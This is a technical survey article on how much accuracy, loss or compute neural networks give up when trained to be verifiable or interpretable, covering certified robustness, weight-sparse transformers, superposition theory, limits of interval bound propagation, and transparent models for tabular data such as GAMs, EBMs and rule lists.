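# The capability cost of training neural networks to be easier to verify or interpret

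## What does it mean to make a network easier to analyse, and how is the cost measured?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training shows it examples and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. This process doesn't reward networks whose workings people can follow, so it usually produces a system that performs well but that its builders cannot explain or vouch for in detail. Some researchers change the training or the structure of the network to make it easier to analyse, which usually makes it worse in other ways. The *capability cost* is how much worse its accuracy, loss, compute use or speed becomes as a result, compared with a well-tuned ordinary model.

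### Proving and reading

"Easier to analyse" covers two aims. *Verification* means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, where a test would check one input at a time. The property that researchers study most is local robustness: small changes to an input should not change the answer. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write it as

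$$\arg\max_j f(x')_j = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $f(x')_j$ is the score that the network gives to label $j$, and the condition on the right lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. Deciding the question exactly is NP-hard, so in the worst case the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Much of the difficulty comes from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a small change to the image can switch a unit on or off, an exact verifier has to consider both cases, and $n$ such units can produce $2^n$ cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still challenging.

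The true share of robust answers usually lies between two measured numbers, because a verifier may run out of time. Adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, is an upper bound, because a better attack might exist. Certified accuracy, the share classified correctly with a proof of robustness, is a lower bound, because a verifier with more time or a better method might prove more.

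*Interpretation* means finding a human-readable account of what a network's internal parts respond to and how they combine to produce the output. It can be combined with verification. For instance, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attaches proofs to circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that carry out a given behaviour. But usually different people work on verification and interpretation, using different tools and reporting the capability cost differently.

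*Post-hoc analysis* tries to verify or explain an ordinarily trained network. *Design for analysis* changes the training or architecture beforehand to make this easier. A network is *interpretable by design* if people can directly read some specified part of its computation.

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of the contrast in verification, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a perturbation radius of 0.1. The starting network had gone through adversarial training, which is training on deliberately perturbed images. Its natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 99.17%. With an hour per image, a verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of the first 100 test images, and the team tried no more because verification took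 so long. They then trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and deleted the smallest weights. The verifier now proved 89.13% of test images robust with a limit of two minutes each, because the sparser weights left it with fewer variables to handle. Natural accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points, to 98.99%. This drop doesn't include any capability the starting network had already lost through adversarial training.

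To make models easier to interpret, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One of their test tasks is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To find out how a model does this, they removed as many internal parts as they could while preserving its performance on the task, freezing each removed part at its average value. In one sparse model, the remaining circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one value that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the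 first value to locate the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the string has to close.

Applying the same pruning to an ordinary, dense model is post-hoc analysis. At equal loss, the dense model's circuits were roughly 16 times larger than those of the sparse models, averaged over 20 tasks. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability.

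Xiao and colleagues still need a verifier, and Gao and colleagues still need a pruning procedure, but their designs change the network being analysed. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of interpretable designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a design as interpretable only if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that altering them alters the output. Many post-hoc tools don't guarantee this. A probe, for example, is a small classifier for detecting a concept in a network's internal activity, and it can succeed even if the network makes no use of the concept. The survey's criterion therefore concerns *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes.

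Designing a network to be interpretable does not make all of it readable, either. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the company Guide Labs built around named concepts. They present the model's interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions about an output, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

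### The units of cost

Papers on image classifiers usually report the loss of capability in percentage points of accuracy. This measure is easy to understand, but the significance of a one-point drop depends on the starting accuracy. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 60% to 59% increases it by 2.5%.

For language models, the usual measure is loss, in units called nats. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, for the right token.

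Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into a *compute multiplier*, which is how many times more training compute the constrained model needs to match an ordinary model's loss. This is a ratio of resources spent to reach a target, as is the claim that one training method is 1.4 times faster than another. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) lists details that such a ratio can leave unclear. The resource may be tokens, training steps, arithmetic operations or seconds. The target may be final loss, a loss reached partway through training, or a score on some task. The baseline may also use settings borrowed from a different method. A claim that depends on these choices can still be true, but it applies more narrowly.

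Cost can also be measured by the number of parameters (the weights and similar trained values), which affects memory use, and by the resources needed for inference, which means running the finished model. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) quotes 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, so a model that is quick to train but slow to run can use more resources overall than one that is slower to train but faster to run. The relative size of a parameter overhead depends on the size of the model. The concept-handling part of the Guide Labs design makes up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale and about 4% at 8 billion.

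These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Dehghani and colleagues compared a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with two variants. One reuses the same weights at every layer, and performs well for its parameter count but poorly for the amount of arithmetic it does. The other activates only some of its many specialised blocks on each input, and performs well for its arithmetic but poorly for its parameter count.

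Sparse weights also create a gap between the number of operations a network needs and the time it takes to run. A computer could skip multiplications by zero, but graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues put the block-multiplying hardware on Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip at about 60 trillion. Calculations that skip scattered zeros mostly cannot use the faster hardware, so removing 999 of every 1,000 weights gives far less than a thousandfold speedup.

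Capability costs from different papers therefore cannot simply be ranked by size. Comparing a 0.18-point drop in accuracy on MNIST with a 100-fold compute multiplier, for example, requires a curve that shows how accuracy changes with compute for the same kind of model on the same data. There is no standard way to convert the last fifth of a point into compute for a digit classifier that is already 99% accurate. A curve relating loss to compute does exist for language models.

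### From loss to compute

As the reference for their scaling sweep, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time, at four compute budgets. They found that the best achievable loss $L$ falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.060}.$$

An ordinary model with $m$ times less compute therefore has a loss $m^{0.060}$ times higher. Run backwards, a model whose loss is $r$ times too high performs like an ordinary model that had $r^{1/0.060}$ times less compute. For a loss 1% too high:

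$$1.01^{1/0.060} \approx 1.18.$$

For a 100-fold loss of efficiency:

$$100^{0.060} \approx 1.32.$$

So offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 1.18 times the compute, and wasting 99% of the compute raises the loss by about 32%. If the loss starts at 2.5 nats, a 1% increase is 0.025 nats and a 32% increase is 0.8 nats. The larger increase cuts the typical probability of the right token from about 8% to under 4%. Madsen and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.002 for the exponent, which barely changes these figures. The same result can look small as a percentage of loss and large as a compute multiplier, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

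The conversion assumes a pure power law, in which loss approaches zero as compute grows, but text is not predictable enough for that. In a separate fit, Madsen and colleagues estimated a loss floor of 1.857 nats, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. With a floor $E$, the law becomes $L = E + AC^{-\gamma}$, and the local exponent is $\gamma(L-E)/L$, which shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. Suppose, for illustration, that the local exponent is 0.060 where the loss is 3.0 nats. With the floor at 1.857, it would be about 0.025 where the loss is 2.2 nats, and a 1% excess there would be equivalent to about 1.5 times the compute. The factor of 1.18 is therefore a rule of thumb for models similar in size and training data to those used to estimate the exponent. It probably understates the compute equivalent of a small excess loss in much larger models, and it gives only a rough sense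 of scale for other data, such as the Python code that Gao and colleagues used.

### Where comparisons go wrong

The capability cost of a constraint is the difference in capability between a model trained with it and an ordinary model, so the cost looks too small if the ordinary model was trained with badly chosen settings. The clearest measurements of this effect come from research on optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights during training. Many papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that several of those papers had used the same poorly tuned AdamW settings as their baseline. Adjusting only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice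 as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, none of the new optimizers sped up training by more than 1.4 times, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

A factor of two in compute corresponds to about 4% of loss by the conversion above, and one poorly tuned setting in the baseline could hide a capability cost of that size. Poor tuning of the constrained method makes the cost look too high instead. Both *CTBENCH* (2024) and Kaulen and colleagues found that certified training, which trains networks so that proofs about them succeed, has suffered from poor tuning.

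Another mistake is to match the two models on size when compute or loss is what matters. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers commonly match parameter counts in the name of fairness, even if one model is much slower. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers on pruning, the removal of weights from a network, and found that sparse networks tend to outperform dense ones with the same number of parameters. Matching on parameter count therefore makes sparsity look like an advantage. Yet the weight-sparse language models need at least 100 times the compute of dense models that perform as well. Both findings can be true because a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered across much larger matrices, and ordinary hardware processes the zeros too.

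Gao and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared circuits. They matched the sparse and dense models on loss and reported the extra compute separately.

Most constraints can be applied at different strengths, and a single pair of models shows the effect of only one. In the MNIST example, the weight penalty alone lowered natural accuracy from 99.17% to 99.00% and allowed proofs for 82.17% of images. Deleting the small weights as well raised the share of images with proofs to 89.13% and lowered accuracy by another 0.01 percentage points. Because the accuracy lost depends on how far the constraint is pushed, a full comparison needs the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither goal can improve without harm to the other. Blalock and colleagues found that most pruning papers reported at most three points on such a curve, often just one, and they recommended at least five.

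The whole curve also shows whether a change moves a model along the front or moves the front itself. When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed total size sparser, its circuits became smaller but it lost capability. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, circuit size and capability both improved. Someone who saw only one model from each experiment could conclude either that readability reduces capability or that it does not.

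### Interpretability is always measured by proxy

Certified accuracy directly measures how often a network is provably correct, though a small enough perturbation radius can make a high score easy to reach. Interpretability has no direct measure. Gao and colleagues count the connections in their circuits, but they say that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". They also tried a second proxy on the same family of models, testing whether a unit's activity could be reduced to on or off without hurting performance on the task. The two proxies gave conflicting results. Fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller, but for models of a fixed total size, more nonzero weights generally made the units easier to reduce to on or off.

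Other groups measure interpretability differently. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores whether an explanation can be found for each weight. Madsen and colleagues use four metrics. In one, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words that a concept promotes fit its human label. The team also had human annotators assess its library of concepts.

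A small loss of capability may mean only that little of the network became readable. The Guide Labs model keeps a residual channel, an unlabelled route that carries whatever the concepts fail to capture. In a smaller trial, its builders removed the channel, which forced every prediction through the concept-handling part and gave a perfect score on their measure of how much the concepts contribute. But the model lost so much capability that they put the channel back. The perfect score would also have overstated how readable the model was, because the measure counts concepts that the model forms on its own during training and that have no human label.

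## Why should being easier to analyse cost anything?

The most general reason to expect a capability cost is a fact about sets. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every network of a given size, and let $\mathcal{G}$ contain those that also satisfy some constraint, such as having at least 99% of their weights equal to zero. Every member of $\mathcal{G}$ is also a member of $\mathcal{F}$, so

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L(g) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f),$$

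where $L$ is the loss on the training data. The best constrained network therefore cannot fit the training data better than the best unconstrained one.

The inequality allows a constraint to reduce performance but doesn't require it to. The two sides are equal if any of the best networks satisfies the constraint, and many networks may be tied for best. The inequality also concerns performance on the training data, whereas a model's users care about new data. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie near a straight line. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten, but a line will usually predict the eleventh better. Similarly, a constraint that excludes overfitted networks can improve performance on new data. Training also explores only some of the possible networks, making small adjustments from a random starting point until the budget runs out, so a constraint can steer it towards a better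 network or a worse one.

How much capability a network loses depends on whether the constraint removes something useful. For interpretation, the best-studied candidate is the use of one unit to represent several features. For verification, it is computation that fast proof methods cannot analyse exactly.

### Storing more features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A network would be easiest to read if every unit were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one feature, but many units are polysemantic and respond to several. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one explanation, called superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping directions.

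Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, work through the smallest case. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a single unit has to carry both. It can store the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$, from which two ReLUs read the features back:

$$\hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h).$$

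If only the first feature is active, $h = 1$, and if only the second is active, $h = -1$. Both readings are right in each case. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network reads both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$.

If the unit may hold only one feature, the network stores $f_1$ perfectly and treats $f_2$ as always absent, which gives an expected error of $p$. With $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.1, or 5 times the 0.02 for sharing. With $p = 0.01$, it is 0.01, or 50 times the 0.0002 for sharing. (Guessing the average value of the missing feature instead of zero only lowers 0.01 to 0.0099.) The relative penalty for giving each unit a single meaning therefore grows as features become rarer, and many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example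 of people with a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

Sharing causes errors through *interference*, in which reading one feature also picks up others that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. At those angles, an active feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts about 0.81 from each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative interference, and a slight negative bias suppresses much of the positive interference. This nonlinear filtering is essential.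 In the one-unit example, a linear readout never recovers more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Polysemantic units do not always indicate superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the two units that carry them. Each unit then responds to both features, though the features do not interfere with each other. Rotating the stored values gives each feature its own unit without losing information. Giving each unit a single meaning makes some loss of information unavoidable only when there are more useful features than units.

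In the toy models, it is easy to remove superposition by adding a penalty on the units' activity to the loss, but reconstruction gets worse. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction should nevertheless be almost free. Let $s$ be the amount of superposition and $s^*$ the amount at which the loss is lowest. The slope of the loss is zero at $s^*$, so for a small reduction $\delta$,

$$L(s^* - \delta) \approx L(s^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} L''(s^*)\,\delta^2.$$

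A reduction one tenth as large then raises the loss by about one hundredth as much. The argument assumes that ordinary training has settled near $s^*$ and that the loss changes smoothly, although individual features in the toy models switch abruptly between sharing a dimension and having their own. If it holds for larger networks, making them slightly more readable reduces capability very little, and most of the reduction in capability comes from requiring features to be completely separate.

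### Computing with shared units

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem. Given $m$ features that are each on or off, the network has to determine for every pair whether both are on. One unit can do this for one pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Covering every pair this way takes $m(m-1)/2$ units, or 499,500 for a thousand features.

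Their alternative connects each unit to a random subset of the features and makes it respond when at least two of them are on. Averaging all the units connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are on. Other active features sometimes trigger these units too, but if only a few features are active at a time, the average dilutes the false signals. The number of units then grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of features, even if the inputs are in superposition. In a deep network the errors could build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that clean up the stored values. This raises the requirement to roughly $m^{2/3}$ units for a logical circuit $m$ features wide.

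Adler and Shavit (2024) also proved a lower limit on network size in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their problem, one architecture must be able to compute any list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. Specifying the list takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, which the weights must store. A layer that connects $n$ units to $n$ units has $n^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, $n^2$ must be at least of order $m' \log m'$. They also constructed a network that comes close to this limit.

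The table gives the number of units required, up to constant factors, when only a few features are active at once.

| Task | One feature per unit | In superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Store $m$ features | $m$ | $\log m$ |
| Compute every pairwise AND of $m$ features | $m^2$ | $\sqrt{m}$, times powers of $\log m$ |
| Compute any chosen list of $m'$ ANDs | $m'$ | between $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ and $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ |

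The second row can fall below the limit in the third because the list of all pairs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to record which list was chosen.

When a network computes a chosen list of features, superposition (letting features share units) saves proportionally more units as the list gets longer. Ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, computing a million features takes about 20,000 shared units, and giving each feature its own unit would take 50 times as many. For 100 million features, the ratio is about 380. Giving every feature its own unit should therefore require a larger relative increase in units as a model represents more features.

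A network that computes each AND in a separate unit can be nearly as compact as one that uses superposition, if it stores only the connections that exist. Adler and Shavit's lower limit of $m' \log m'$ bits applies to both. A unit that computes a single AND needs only two incoming connections, and recording which two takes on the order of $\log m'$ bits. But as an ordinary matrix, a layer connecting a million units to a million others has $10^{12}$ entries, almost all zero, while a layer with 20,000 units shared through superposition has $4 \times 10^8$. Hardware that processes the zeros would do 2,500 times as much work. On this account, much of the extra computation needed to remove superposition comes from using hardware built for dense matrices.

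Elhage and colleagues similarly argued that the real constraint on a model is arithmetic, and that ordinary architectures do arithmetic for every unit whether or not it is active. If inactive units required none, one could split each polysemantic unit into several dedicated ones without adding arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this arithmetic by switching on only some blocks of units for each input, so they should need less superposition.

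The theorems describe growth rates and can be uninformative at realistic sizes. In the easiest version of the all-pairs problem, where every input has its own unit, the bound for $m$ features grows as $\log^8 m$ divided by the square of the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million features. With an error of 0.1 and a constant of one, the formula gives 2.5 trillion units, more than the 500 billion needed for one unit per pair. The theorems also assume that features are strictly on or off. Adler and Shavit's lower limit applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a network that needs only one particular function may be much smaller.

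Training can find solutions in which features share hidden units. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature needs two units, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 units could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the trained networks shared units and represented more than 40 features.

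Shi and colleagues review less clear results from another task. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage vanished without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the corrected task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large individual mistakes more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven units. Requiring features to use separate units would apparently not have worsened performance with squared error, because ordinary training did not benefit from sharing units between features.

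### Interference in a trained language model

Superposition affects weights as well as units. If many features pass through a narrow channel, the effective connections between them also overlap, and some become large without serving a useful purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a network trained to imitate a larger one with known connections, and found that a connection's effect on the loss predicts whether it belongs to the intended circuit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied this measure to a transformer trained on real text.

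Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and its parts exchange information through a 256-dimensional channel. They replaced its polysemantic units with 4,096 more readable features, using an auxiliary network trained to imitate that part of the model. Then they multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which produced about 331 million virtual weights, each an explicit connection between a pair of parts.

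One example is completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" has to follow the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. If the virtual weights had been trained separately, nothing would have pushed this one to become large.

To see how common such weights are, Turner and colleagues sampled 7,765 virtual weights and measured how the average loss changed when they removed each one. About 48% of the weights were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% were harmful, though many of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total measured benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm, and the most influential weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Interference therefore does little damage in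 this model compared with what the connections contribute.

They also tested how many virtual weights the model could do without. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, from a starting loss of 3.38. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. When they kept only 1%, roughly the original number, the model performed much worse. A version of this model with every connection written out separately would therefore need to be much larger, at least with this choice of features. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice would allow a sparser description. Also, because they removed weights from a finished model, the result may not hold for a network trained from the start without superposition, which might arrange its computation differently.

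### What cheap proofs cannot follow

Interference also makes a network easier to attack, because small changes to many unrelated features can together shift the reading of an important one. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. They infer that a robust network may have to represent fewer features, which would reduce its capability even if nobody tried to prove anything about it. Requiring a proof can reduce capability further.

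Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound for every value through the network, is among the cheapest ways to prove robustness. It can fail even when the network is robust. Take three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, and suppose the network should give a negative output at the outer two and a positive one in the middle. This network does so:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|.$$

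The network classifies all three points correctly for every perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ below 1. Around the middle point, where $x$ is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, its true output never falls below $1 - \varepsilon$. IBP bounds each ReLU separately, so its lower bound on the output includes the case where both reach $\varepsilon$ at once, although one of them is always zero. That bound is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the proof fails once the radius reaches 0.5.

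A different network can do better, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP certify these three points at every radius below 1. A network that is correct at all those radii must output exactly zero at both −1 and 1. Their main theorem implies that if two inputs give the same output, IBP reports that output as possible on some interval strictly between them. IBP's lower bound for the middle point therefore reaches zero before the radius reaches 1.

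The limit is more severe for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating labels. They show that IBP cannot certify all of them at radius $\alpha$ once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, which is nine points for a radius of 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any number of points on a line if no interval proof is required.

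These are limits on exactness, and approximation is much easier. Mirman and colleagues cite earlier proofs that IBP-friendly networks can approximate continuous functions and that two hidden layers can be enough. In the three-point problem, each fixed radius below 1 has a network that works, but no single network works for all of them. Networks that are easier to analyse may need to be larger or deeper, but still be able to approximate the same functions.

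Tighter convex relaxations help only partly. A convex relaxation encloses the possible values of a network's units in a simple convex region. IBP, the crudest kind, uses boxes. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise-linear functions a ReLU network can represent with exact bounds. Earlier work had shown that for some convex functions, even of one variable, no ReLU network has exact IBP bounds. Tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more one-variable functions, and can do so for exponentially more networks that represent the same function, which might make suitable networks easier to find. With several inputs, however, even the tightest relaxations that treat each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for convex, increasing piecewise-linear functions, a class that includes the maximum of two numbers.

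These impossibility results all assume exact real numbers, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a positive result for networks that use rounded arithmetic, so the strict limits may not carry over to software. Like the other existence proofs, this result does not show that training will find such a network.

### From theorems to real networks

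Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for a gap seen in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best certified accuracy at the time was 60.5%, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy on unperturbed images. The theorem doesn't establish this explanation. The obstacle it identifies appears when the perturbation radius approaches half the distance between differently labelled points, and the proof doesn't show that the radius used for CIFAR-10 is that large. The gap also includes any accuracy lost by making a network robust, whether or not that robustness can be certified. Certified training may do badly because suitable networks are too large or too hard to find, and expressivity results cannot distinguish between these causes.

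The theory of superposition predicts that the penalty for using single-meaning units is larger for tasks that involve many rare features, such as modelling general text, than for tasks with a few common ones. It also predicts that the penalty is smaller when measured in arithmetic than in number of units, if the hardware can skip inactive units and zero weights.

Nobody can yet put a figure on this for a real model, because nobody knows how many features one uses. Adler and Shavit cite a study that extracted about 12 million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024. The study's researchers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Larger models have more units, but they may also represent more features. The pressure for features to share units will increase with scale if the number of useful features grows faster than the number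 of units, and ease if it grows more slowly.

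## Where do transparent models already match opaque ones?

In many tables of data, a few common features provide most of the predictive information, so transparent models should lose relatively little accuracy there. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a quantity someone chose to record, such as income or missed payments. Many of the best models for tables are not neural networks, but comparing transparent models with opaque ones on this data still shows how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable.

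### Sums of curves

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each column its own curve, reads off one number per column and adds the numbers up. Recent versions also allow a few terms that depend on two or more columns jointly. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, write the model as

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{I} f_I(x_I).$$

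Here $x_j$ is the value in column $j$, $f_j$ is that column's curve, $\beta$ is a constant, and each $I$ is a small set of columns, usually a pair. The function $g$ links the sum to the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum $s$ is usually the log-odds, so the predicted probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to predict default, with $\beta = -2.0$ (the numbers here are invented). An applicant's debts are 45% of income, which adds 0.9. One year in the current job adds 0.4, and a record with no missed payments subtracts 0.6. A pairwise term for high debt combined with a new job adds 0.3. The sum is −1.0, so the predicted probability of default is about 27%. If debts were 20% of income, the debt curve might give −0.3 and the pairwise term 0, so the sum would be −2.5 and the probability about 8%. The prediction comes entirely from this sum, so the bank needs no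 separate explanation of it.

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) points out that GAMs are more accurate than simple linear models because their curves can take any shape. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of small decision trees. Training cycles through the columns many times. For each column, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using only that column, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to the column's curve. The trees for each column add up to a single stepped curve. A similar procedure then fits the pairwise terms.

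XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the standard *gradient-boosted trees*, also add up many small trees that correct earlier errors. But each of their trees can split on several columns, so the sum no longer separates into curves that a person could plot. Comparing an EBM with XGBoost therefore shows roughly how much the more complicated interactions improve predictions. An EBM can also be hard to take in, since a table with 200 columns gives 200 curves.

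### Short trees and rule lists

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and people can follow it if it is short. Older algorithms choose one question at a time, taking whichever looks best at that point, and can end up with a much larger tree than they need. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, instead defines the best tree as the one that minimises

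$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and the size can be the number of leaves, the end points at which the tree gives an answer. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the price of an extra leaf. If $\lambda = 0.01$, a tree with 10 leaves and 20% error scores 0.30, and a tree with 5 leaves and 23% error scores 0.28, so the smaller tree wins.

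Finding the list of if-then rules that best balances accuracy against length is computationally hard in the worst case, but an algorithm called CORELS did it in under a minute for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The resulting list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these three rules have similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts rely on in parole and bail decisions.

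The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about the capability cost. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin also cites two studies that are more relevant because they compare interpretable methods with standard machine-learning ones. Both kinds of method predicted reoffending about equally well.

### How large is the gap on tables?

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 runs to tune and test them. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. A more interpretable model is therefore not necessarily less accurate, though transparent models could still be somewhat worse on average.

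*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods for regression (predicting a number) and seven for classification (predicting a category) on 216 tables. EBMs ranked at or near the top in both. Methods that search for small models, such as optimal trees, took much longer to train. The study included no opaque models, so its results cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

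*TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, does include both kinds. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They rate models by Elo, the system used for chess players. If one model's rating is $\Delta$ points above another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

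which is 91% for a gap of 400 points. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings as of October 2026. The last column of the table below is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce the model's error, averaged over all 51 datasets.

| Model | Overall Elo | Classification (38 tables) | Regression (13 tables) | Possible error reduction |
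|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained transformer | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1,406 | 1,395 | 1,577 | 16.3% |
| CatBoost | 1,389 | 1,391 | 1,497 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost | 1,336 | 1,340 | 1,422 | 18.1% |
| **EBM** | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 | 21.2% |
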